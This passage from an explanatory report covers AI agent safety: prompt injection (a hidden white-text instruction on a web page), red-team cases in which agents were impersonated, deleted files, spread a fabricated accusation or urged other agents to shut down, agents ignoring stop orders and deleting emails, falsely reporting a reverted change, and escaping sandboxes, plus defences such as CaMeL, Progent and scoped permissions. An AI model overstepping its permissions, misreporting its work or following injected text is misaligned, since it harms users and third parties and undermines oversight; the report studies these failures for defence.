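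Mythos 5's training records are also ambiguous. In about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one case it used a colleague's payment card to buy a ticket, saying it was in a sandbox "anyway". Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks with no proper solution. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, and it would probably have become more common if training had steadily rewarded it. Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

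One of Anthropic's training decisions probably made things worse. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some deliberately impossible tasks, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure, and another version without them. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the impossible tasks made a model lazy. In a later experiment, a version with more training on impossible tasks averaged about 2.8 on the biased-reasoning test, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

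The cases Anthropic disclosed in October fit this account better than the idea that agents were confused by war games. Southern reports that Anthropic describes most of them as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. According to iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), the company links this behavior to reward hacking and is still revising its training environments so they do not reward getting around limits. It also repeats that a model's explanations cannot reliably establish its motives.

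Persistence does not cover every case, however. Haiku 4.5, for example, met no obstacle before it sent the false murder tip.

Outsiders can't easily check the explanation from training, because only Anthropic holds the training records. METR's investigation of the incidents could help, since Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December. Its 5 November report on Anthropic is separate and covers the company's use of AI in research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

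## How can a stranger's text redirect an agent?

A stranger can redirect an agent by putting an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives the stranger's text in the same form as its user's request. Developers have made the attack much harder since 2025, but no training method rules it out. The more dependable defences limit what an agent can do once it has read outside text.

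After a prompt injection, an agent works on a task set by someone other than its user, and the user may not notice. This differs from the agents that broke into companies during tests, which were still working on tasks their testers had set.

### From a web page to an unwanted email

An agent's software can label which text came from the user and which from a web page, but the labels are also text. A model learns in training to give more weight to some parts of the context than to others, but nothing forces it to do so every time. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

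Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website's form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse".

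Suppose Maria asks an agent with a browser and a mailbox to find a botanical garden's opening hours. The garden's page lists them, but someone has added a line below in white text on a white background, asking AI assistants to email the gift shop for a free seed catalogue. Maria wouldn't see the line, but the browser tool returns all the text on the page, and the software running the agent adds it to the context after her request.

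The model now has two requests, one from Maria and one from the page. It may ignore the page's request or mention it to Maria. It may also treat the request as part of the job and write a tool call that sends the email. The software then carries out the call, because Maria allowed the agent to send email and the call doesn't show where the request came from. The agent reports the opening hours, and the gift shop receives an email that Maria never meant to send.

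The attacker only needed to put text where an agent would read it, such as in a product review, a comment or an email. Anyone can do this without stealing a password or breaking into Maria's computer.

Text written for people can also redirect an agent. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested whether email agents would follow links in phishing emails, which are written to trick people into giving up their passwords. The test covered 11 models and 10 sets of standing instructions. One older model, GPT-4o-mini, let through under 1 per cent of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first and 97 per cent when they stressed efficiency.

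Litvak's most effective instructions had the models check whether an email's links led to the sender's domain. When the attacker registered one domain and used it for both the sender address and the links, the instructions lost up to half their effectiveness at detecting phishing. The models followed the rule correctly, but the attacker controlled what they were checking. The emails were synthetic, so these figures may not carry over to a real inbox.

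### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Maria's unwanted email was harmless because it contained nothing private. If the hidden instruction had been to send a recent bank statement, the same steps would have been theft. That theft would have required all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" Willison warns against: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

Taking away any one of them stops the theft. Without access to Maria's mailbox, the agent can't find the statement. If it reads only pages Maria wrote, it never sees the attacker's request. If it can't send anything out, the agent might still open the statement and copy it into its notes, but the attacker would never receive it.

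Willison lists 17 products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent to an attacker. People who connect tools from different suppliers have no vendor to make that fix for them. A single tool can also supply all three elements. GitHub's official connector for agents could read bug reports that anyone can file, access private code and publish changes.

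It is hard to completely prevent an agent from leaking data, because any web request can carry data. Even a link that the agent shows its user can leak data once the user clicks it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and widens it. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
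- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what it does. Because [C] includes changes as well as messages, the rule covers an injected instruction to delete files, which the trifecta doesn't.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives spam containing an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The designers could drop [A] by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or drop [B] by running it where there is no sensitive data. They could also restrict [C], so that it writes only to trusted recipients or a person checks each draft. An agent may change which of the three it has partway through a job. For example, it could search the web without access to private files, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening those files.

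The rule protects users better than it protects third parties. One design Meta considers acceptable is a research assistant that has no private data but can fill in forms on any website. Injected text could still make it send false enquiries to a hundred small businesses. Maria's agent could likewise have emailed the gift shop even if her mailbox had been empty. An agent that can't send anything may still give its user a false answer taken from a hostile page.

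Meta acknowledges several of these gaps and adds that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or stop people from using agents to produce spam. A design that depends on approval also fails if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

### What strangers got by asking

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had all three properties and would talk to almost anyone. In February 2026 they ran six OpenClaw agents, four on the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with permanent storage, an email account and access to a private server on the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

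Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The aim was to find out which failures were possible, so the study's eleven cases don't measure how often such failures would occur.

Many of the attacks were ordinary requests. Two agents, Doug and Mira, ran commands and handled files for people who weren't their owner, as long as the request didn't look harmful. A researcher told another agent, Ash, that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash listed the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, then provided the full text of nine.

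An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, bank details and medical information. It had reacted to the wording of the request and overlooked what its answer would disclose.

Other researchers pretended to be the owner. One changed a Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed that the underlying user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, without the earlier conversation to refer to, Ash accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative access. After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same disguise to get Ash to email all its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named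 person. Ash also tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook, but its account there was already suspended.

In the most elaborate case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash followed the new rules. It tried to talk other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked, which extended the researcher's reach.

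Persistent pressure also redirected Ash, which had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every remedy Ash offered, so Ash removed names, then erased its records about the researchers, and finally agreed to leave the server, though it refused to delete its whole memory file. Chris ended the episode with one message telling Ash that the server belonged to Ash.

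In another case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after checking twice with the researcher, it wiped its own email setup. It said the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the message in the online mailbox. He also had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

Some of the damage involved wasted or overloaded computing resources rather than private data or harmful messages. On a researcher's instructions, two agents answered each other's messages for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each disabled one mail server. Agents also responded to brief requests by starting background programs that had no set end, then reported the job as done.

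Two of the eleven cases were of a different kind. In one, Kimi's provider repeatedly cut off an agent's answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. In the other, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, which was useful and relied on the same openness between agents that had let the constitution spread.

### Which attempts failed

Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that failed. In one, a researcher hid malicious instructions in code and in an image and tried to make an agent spread them to other agents. The researcher also tried to switch off the agent's safety rules with fake settings and invented administrator labels. The agent rejected all of these, including more than 14 variations of the labels. Agents also refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored emails directly.

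In another attempt, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents dismissed the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. If the story had been true, the impostor would have given the same reassuring answer. The fifth failed attempt was more encouraging, because Doug recognised a series of requests as an attempt to explore its files and warned Mira, which had been complying. The two agents then agreed to be more careful.

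Most of the failed attacks were recognisable as attacks, while many of the successful ones resembled an assistant's routine work. This suggests that training had taught the models to recognise suspicious text but not to track who was entitled to ask for what. The failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, because several researchers had failed to impersonate Chris before one succeeded by opening a new channel.

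Shapira and colleagues argue that part of the problem is built into these systems. OpenClaw identifies the owner to the model in text, which the model can't verify. Including the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions would have made the impersonation harder. An agent that also uses email and other sites would need an equally dependable identifier on each.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

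If a model can't reliably separate commands from data, developers can try to separate them in the software around it. The best-known design is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that plans and acts and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together.

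Suppose Maria now asks for the garden's opening hours to be emailed to Ana, her sister:

1. A planning model reads Maria's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to fetch the page, extract the hours, look up Ana's address and send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The text of the page goes to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. It reads the page and returns the opening hours.
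4. The interpreter stores the hours with tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy and blocks any call that breaks it.

The hidden line about seed catalogues may well mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send an email or add a step to the program. The planning model, which wrote the steps, never received the line.

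The tags deal with a subtler attack. Suppose Maria had asked the agent to send her booking details to the address on the garden's page. The plan would then include sending an email, and an attacker could redirect it by changing the address. CaMeL's tags record that the address came from a web page and that only certain people may read the booking, so a suitable policy can stop the message. But CaMeL can't check whether the opening hours are correct, so a page with false hours could still lead Ana to arrive when the garden is closed.

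Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that gives agents tools such as email and calendars and exposes them to injected instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, and that agents completed tasks about as well as they did without it. The protection doesn't depend on how well the model itself resists injected instructions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design doesn't require access to a model's inner workings, so a company can apply it to a commercial model.

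The same paper points out some practical weaknesses. Even restricted Python has features, such as error handling, that make it difficult to prove where information can flow. Fixing the plan in advance also suits some jobs better than others. An agent can easily plan "send Ana the opening hours" before reading anything, but not "deal with whatever came in this morning", because the right steps depend on what is in the emails. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents, where one agent's output may carry injected text to the next. It predicts that the design will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code.

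CaMeL also depends on correctly identifying which text comes from the user. In the Discord case, the impostor's message would have gone to the planning model as a trusted request, and the interpreter would have protected a plan based on that request.

### How often attacks succeed

Most agents in use don't have a design like CaMeL's and depend largely on the model's training and on filters. Published attack rates have fallen quickly, but they vary widely with what the agent is doing and how many times the attacker may try:

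| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Browser | Several, keeping the best | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | Several, keeping the best | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's general test | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical screen, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
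| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

The Sonnet figures come from *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reported attack rates as high as 92 per cent for competing models in November 2025. The Decoder also reported the July 2026 results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The security firm Gray Swan may have used different attacks in its 2025 and 2026 tests, so the Opus 4.5 row isn't directly comparable with the later ones.

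An attack that rarely works on the first attempt is more likely to work if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38 per cent in ten attempts and about 99 per cent in a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. The first few repeats therefore helped the attacker almost as much as they would if attempts were independent, but later ones helped much less, probably because the model resisted some kinds of attack every time.

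A score of zero in 129 scenarios is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. Real attackers also change their methods when the old ones stop working.

Other developers' models have had mixed results. *Domain-Conditioned Safety* cites a benchmark in which attacks redirected six web agents in 25 per cent of cases on average, from 13 per cent for GPT-5 to 43 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Buttons were up to 3.5 times as effective as links. Those models are now old. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-5.6 had few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, which web agents spend their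 time reading.

### Can better training close the gap?

Critics accept that training lowers the rate of successful attacks but argue that it can't provide a guarantee, because an instruction can be phrased in endless ways and an attacker can keep trying until one works. Willison especially criticises filters sold as catching 95 per cent of attacks, which would be a failing grade in web security. Shapira and colleagues call prompt injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* argues that neither training nor defensive prompts offer a formal guarantee against an attacker who adapts.

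Developers largely concede that prompt injection remains unsolved. OpenAI calls it an open challenge and, according to The Decoder, admitted in December 2025 that it might never be fully solved. The company wants people to be able to trust its browser agent as they would a highly competent colleague who knows about security, though even such a colleague can be tricked. It trains the model against attacks and has set up a "rapid response loop" to find and fix new weaknesses, according to ITPro.

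Anthropic says browsers are unusually exposed because every page, advertisement and embedded document could contain an attack, and because a redirected agent can do so many things in a browser. It tests its browser extension against an attacker that combines many known techniques. By late 2025 it had reduced the attacker's success rate to about 1 per cent, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as still a meaningful risk.

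Whether 1 per cent is acceptable depends on how many agents read the hostile text and what they can do afterwards. If a million agents read the same page and the rate held, the page would redirect 10,000 of them. That would mean 10,000 bad summaries if the agents could only summarise, but it could mean 10,000 stolen inboxes if they had mailboxes. An attacker who finds a phrasing that works can also paste it into many pages, whereas an agent's ordinary mistakes are scattered across its work.

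Developers respond by adding more layers of defence. Microsoft, for example, marks outside text so that its models can recognise it and runs separate software to detect attacks. But *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that even leading models wrongly flagged a substantial share of pages that contained no injection. Its test set includes 32,187 injections found on live web pages between September 2025 and September 2026, each paired with the same page without the injection.

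False alarms matter because most pages are clean. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, a detector that caught every injection but flagged 2 per cent of clean pages would raise about 20 false alarms for each real attack. An owner facing that many may well switch the detector off.

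## How can an agent's access be limited?

An instruction to an agent works only while it is in the model's context and the model gives it enough weight. A software-enforced permission works even if a stranger's text has redirected the model or the model is trying to get around an obstacle, as long as the software has no gap on the route the agent takes. Operators need both, because nobody can write a software rule against every bad action. The most dependable protection combines several simple restrictions on tools, accounts and connections, so that if one fails, another still holds.

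### When an instruction disappears

In early 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the agent's context, and Yue says the compression dropped her instruction. The agent then trashed and archived hundreds of emails. It kept going after she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

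Afterwards the agent told Yue that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is consistent with her explanation, because her question had repeated the instruction. The agent also saved a "hard rule" about getting approval to its memory file, but the model can overlook that text as it did the original instruction. A credential that could read mail but not change it would have prevented the changes however much of the context the software dropped. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with read-only access.

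Users of coding agents often report similar failures. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 user reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. They used language models to narrow these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work. The most common type was breaking an explicit constraint or instruction, which happened in 221 cases (40.4 per cent). Destructive operations, such as deleting files, occurred in 24.5 per cent. One incident could count under several types.

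In one case, a developer told an agent to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly reported that it had reversed the change. Write-protecting the existing files would have enforced the instruction.

The 40.4 per cent is a share of reported failures, so, like the count of incidents on X, it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. In 18.3 per cent of the incidents in the study, an agent got past an access control or acted without the required authorisation, so operators have to test restrictions as well as switch them on.

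Instructions still help keep agents within their permitted access. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes Siren, a test that Anthropic published on 24 November. Six Claude models did routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful material left outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 misused that material in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent, and the newest models in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to misuse it.

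This is a large improvement, but a rate of 0.6 per cent still means that an agent would overstep about six times in 1,000 such scenarios. Ordinary use should produce lower rates, because the models were tested without the safeguards of released products and the scenarios were designed to elicit overstepping. Even so, Anthropic tells customers in its documentation that a model's behaviour is not a security control.

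### Tools, arguments and credentials

The simplest way to apply least privilege is to leave out tools that the task doesn't need. The software has to omit these tools from the list the model reads and also refuse any calls to them. Leaving out general tools, such as a command line, matters most, because an agent with a command line and an open internet connection can often write its own replacement for a missing email tool.

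Software can also check a call's arguments, which are the details the model fills in, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. A payment tool might allow payments only to three named suppliers, and only up to $50. Such checks work well on numbers, addresses and file names but poorly on free text, since a simple rule can confirm who will receive an email but not whether what it says is true.

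The site that issues an agent's access key enforces a third kind of limit, which holds even if the agent's software fails. Many sites can issue a key that covers only one folder or project, or that can read but not write. A key can also expire. A one-hour key stolen at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average, while a stolen password works until somebody changes it. Expiry does little to stop an agent from misusing its own key, because the operator's software will keep renewing it.

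An agent can use a credential without being able to read it. The operator keeps the key in a separate program outside the sandbox, and that program adds it to each approved request. Anthropic now tells its outside testers to keep keys for its models outside the test environment. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that could read credentials. While debugging an authorisation error, it searched the developer's computer for them, used what it found and exposed the secrets in an outside service's logs.

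### Sites, sandboxes and caps

A network allowlist lets an agent reach only the sites on the list. It applies to every program the agent runs, including programs the agent writes. A list of forbidden sites is much weaker, because nobody can name every free email provider in advance. Willison worries that an agent with a browser could sign up for a new webmail account. That worry applies to an agent with an open connection, but not to one that can reach only three sites, none of which offers email.

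A sandbox restricts an agent's access to files and running programs as well as its connections. The agent's instructions, permissions and logs should be kept where it can't change them. MJ Rathbun, the agent in the matplotlib case, could rewrite its own personality file. Deng and colleagues warn that OpenClaw lets users turn off both the sandbox and the check that a plugin comes from its stated source.

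Caps limit how much an agent can do before somebody notices a problem. If software allows *c* actions an hour and a person takes *T* hours to discover a fault and stop the agent, the agent can take at most *c* × *T* faulty actions. For example, an agent limited to five emails an hour, with an owner who checks every 12 hours, could send at most 60 bad emails before the owner stops it. The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with separate caps could send 600.

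A monthly spending cap of $20, enforced by the cloud provider, would have prevented one of the costliest errors in the coding study. A developer asked an agent to set up cloud storage for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for storage that should have cost about $30.

Caps on recipients protect outsiders more directly. After the complaints about AI Village, its organisers told their agents to email only people who had emailed them first. Software could enforce this rule by checking each recipient against the senders in the agent's inbox. Caps help little when a single action can do serious harm, such as publishing an accusation.

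### Drafts, delays and undo

An operator can't remove the risky actions that an agent is there to perform, but may be able to make them reversible. In the earlier formula for expected harm, *n* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *h*, caps reduce *n*, the number of actions. Drafts, delays and undo increase *r*, the share of errors that someone catches or reverses.

An agent limited to drafts can write messages but has no permission to send them, so nothing reaches a third party until a person sends it. This arrangement is the safest but also the slowest.

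The software can delay a message by holding it for a set time so that a person can cancel it. If someone checks the queue at random moments, once an hour on average, the chance of at least one check during a delay of *d* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*d*). That is 39 per cent for half an hour and 95 per cent for three hours. A short delay therefore adds little protection unless someone is watching the queue, and no delay helps if the person checking doesn't recognise the mistake.

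An owner can undo an agent's changes if the earlier version has been kept. Mail services usually keep deleted messages for some weeks, so an owner in Yue's position can often get them back. Programmers can save a checkpoint before an agent starts, as Al Hasan and Biswas recommend for high-impact tasks. In one of their cases, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code in an eight-hour session and put 23 days of work at risk. A checkpoint would have limited the loss to that session, provided the agent's credential did not also allow it to delete the checkpoint.

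Undo mostly covers the operator's own files and accounts, not what other people have already read.

### How Progent checks each tool call

An operator with many tools needs a systematic way to write these restrictions down. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a written policy. Unlike CaMeL, the program doesn't require developers to rebuild the agent.

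Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and may set conditions on the arguments. It can also specify what happens after a refusal, such as stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, sent through the chat service Slack. In simplified notation, the policy for the last step is:

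```
allow search_emails   when sender == "alice" and subject == "TODOs for the week"
allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails     when recent == 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

Before a call runs, Progent applies any rules that forbid it, then looks for one that allows it. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. In the example, one of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call even if the model tries to follow the instruction. The agent can still send Alice's summary.

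The user's request alone did not contain enough information to write this policy, because the agent learned what the tasks were only after it opened Alice's email. A language model therefore writes a first policy from the request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This creates a new weakness, since injected text might cause the model to propose a dangerous permission.

Progent deals with this by checking whether each policy change widens the agent's access. A change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies without using a language model. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions for approval. In one set of tests, only 6 per cent of changes were expansions.

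Shi and colleagues measured the effect with two collections of prompt injection attacks, using GPT-4o, by now an old model:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

With Progent, agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as they did without it, partly because Progent can restrict a tool's arguments. A simpler defence that removed whole tools blocked more legitimate work. It also let more attacks through, because any tool the task required could still be used in any way.

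The figures in the table come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent, so most of the benefit came from restricting the agent before it had read any untrusted text. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, though a researcher checking policies for an experiment is probably more attentive than a user at work.

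*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) includes an outside critique of Progent, which argues that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand and that hostile text may cause the update process to loosen a policy. The solver protects against such loosening only if whoever approves policy expansions rejects the bad ones.

Progent also can't prevent harm done through calls that the task requires. A hostile page could persuade a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product, and the purchase would still comply with the policy. The current version doesn't handle agents that work by clicking on a screen, where a call contains a position instead of a named action. The tests measured injected attacks, so they provide little evidence about agents that try to get around a restriction on their own.

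### A worked example

Suppose the volunteers who maintain an open-source charting library want an agent to answer routine questions in their public GitHub forum. They could give it these permissions:

1. **Tools.** The agent can search the documentation and code, read a question and submit a reply. It has no browser, command line, mailbox or payment tool.
2. **Arguments.** A reply must go to an open question in this forum, contain at most 3,000 characters and link only to the project's documentation.
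3. **Credential.** The key belongs to an account labelled as automated and can only read and comment in this forum. It expires after an hour, and a program outside the sandbox holds and renews it.
4. **Network.** The sandbox can connect only to that program, which checks each call before passing it on. It has no direct connection to GitHub or any other site.
5. **Sandbox.** The agent has a read-only copy of the documentation and code, and a temporary folder that the software deletes after each question. It can't edit its instructions, permissions or logs.
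6. **Caps.** The agent can post 20 replies a day and two per question, and can use $5 worth of computing a day. Only one copy runs at a time.
7. **Delay.** Each reply waits three hours in a queue where any maintainer can cancel it. A reply that tags anyone except the person asking stays a draft until a maintainer publishes it.
8. **Stopping.** Any maintainer can cancel the key and hide all the agent's replies.

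The agent reads strangers' text and can write in public, but it can read only public information, so it satisfies Meta's Rule of Two. The next table compares these permissions with what agents did in earlier incidents.

| Incident | Would the permissions have stopped it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's blog post about a volunteer | Yes | The agent has no blog and can't search the web for personal details |
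| AI Village's unwanted emails | Yes | It has no mailbox and replies only to people who asked |
| The false murder tip | Yes | It can't reach the police site |
| Intrusion into the Australian health portal | Yes | It can't reach the portal |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Yes, if the sandbox holds | It can't reach an email provider or the package registry |
| Invented people on GitHub | Yes, if the sandbox holds | It can't open accounts or write to other projects |
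| The attack through Cline's bug reports | Mostly | A stranger's text could still redirect it, but it has no part in releasing software |
| False claims that a charity had adopted a tool | No | A false statement fits in a permitted reply |
| Messages left for other agents | No | A permitted reply can contain them |
| OpenAI's models leaving their test environment | Not reliably | The permissions assume that the sandbox has no flaw the agent can exploit |

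Most of the protection comes from the short list of tools and the closed network, but those limits would have prevented several of the agents from doing their assigned work. For example, MJ Rathbun's job was to submit code to other people's projects, which this agent can't do. The table shows that the permissions suit a narrow task, but the same approach may not make a broad task as safe.

The main remaining danger is bad advice. The agent could tell a newcomer to run a command that deletes files without breaking any of the listed rules. If it posted its full 20 replies a day and 2 per cent of them were harmful, it would post about 12 harmful replies a month. Maintainers can catch these replies during the delay, but only if they read the queue.

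### Where scoping falls short

The fourth permission is stricter than an ordinary allowlist, which would allow all of GitHub. Anthropic warns in its documentation, according to Exame, that permission to connect to a site covers the whole site, not just the operation the customer had in mind. With an open connection to GitHub, the agent could read text that strangers had planted in any project. If it obtained another account, it could also post wherever that account allowed. AISI's agents invented people and left messages for each other on GitHub, a site that many coding agents need.

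An operator can close part of this gap by checking individual requests or by supplying a local copy of the material. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and a local collection of common tools might have met much of that need without giving them anywhere to post. But a local copy goes out of date and lacks anything the operator didn't think to include.

With any kind of scoping, an operator who can't predict what a task will require may grant broad access in advance to avoid interruptions. It is safer to start with narrow access, record each refusal and add a permission when the same legitimate need recurs. Someone also has to remove permissions the agent no longer uses, which is easy to neglect because an unused permission causes no visible problem.

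According to Exame, Anthropic's documentation warns customers that an agent may try another route after being blocked, as agents did in several of the 2026 incidents. Progent's default error message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and finish the task. This is useful if the policy has no gaps, but it also encourages the agent to look for them. In Anthropic's replay experiments, agents that could end an impossible task without penalty often did, which suggests that a better message for serious refusals would offer that option. Progent can already stop the agent or ask the user instead of returning an error message.

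Tight limits also make an agent less useful. The charting library's agent can't check whether another package has changed, even when that change is the answer to the question. If users find the limits too annoying, they may turn them off altogether, so a somewhat looser policy can end up protecting more.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 31 August it admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. As part of a security effort begun in April, it had already blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but that effort had missed evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies.

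Cyber tests now run offline by default and should permit no outside connection except to the model. Testers have to verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task has a solution and ask the model to try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. In its own tests, Anthropic added a classifier that checks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

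AISI still expects some tests to need the internet, but staff must now justify each decision to grant access. The institute already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is adding them to its cyber ranges. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. It now designs tests assuming that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

The October cases led Anthropic to cut live web access for all its internal evaluations, Southern reported. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company dropped some public benchmarks or moved them offline. Anthropic also tested its new blocking tools against the cases it had found, and they stopped every one. This check was necessary, but it is weak evidence that the tools would stop new kinds of misbehaviour, since the developers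 knew what they had to catch. The company also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation and more frequent monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

Anthropic had apparently not announced a return to live access by early December.

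## Does asking a person for approval work?

Asking a person for approval works when requests are rare, explain what the action will do, and reach someone with the time and knowledge to judge it. It works badly as a check on every step, because people soon approve almost everything. In a controlled test, 1,053 paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Even careful approval mainly protects the user, who may not object to an action that harms someone else.

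### How an approval step works

In an approval step, the software pauses the model's tool call, asks the user to approve it, and runs it only if the user agrees. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally read files freely but asked before changing them or running most commands.

If the user refuses, the software normally reports this to the model, and the agent can try something else. If nobody answers, the outcome depends on the design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent wait for an answer before high-risk, irreversible or expensive actions. For medium-risk actions, it suggests a notice and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel before the action goes ahead. Such a short delay helps only a user who is already watching the screen.

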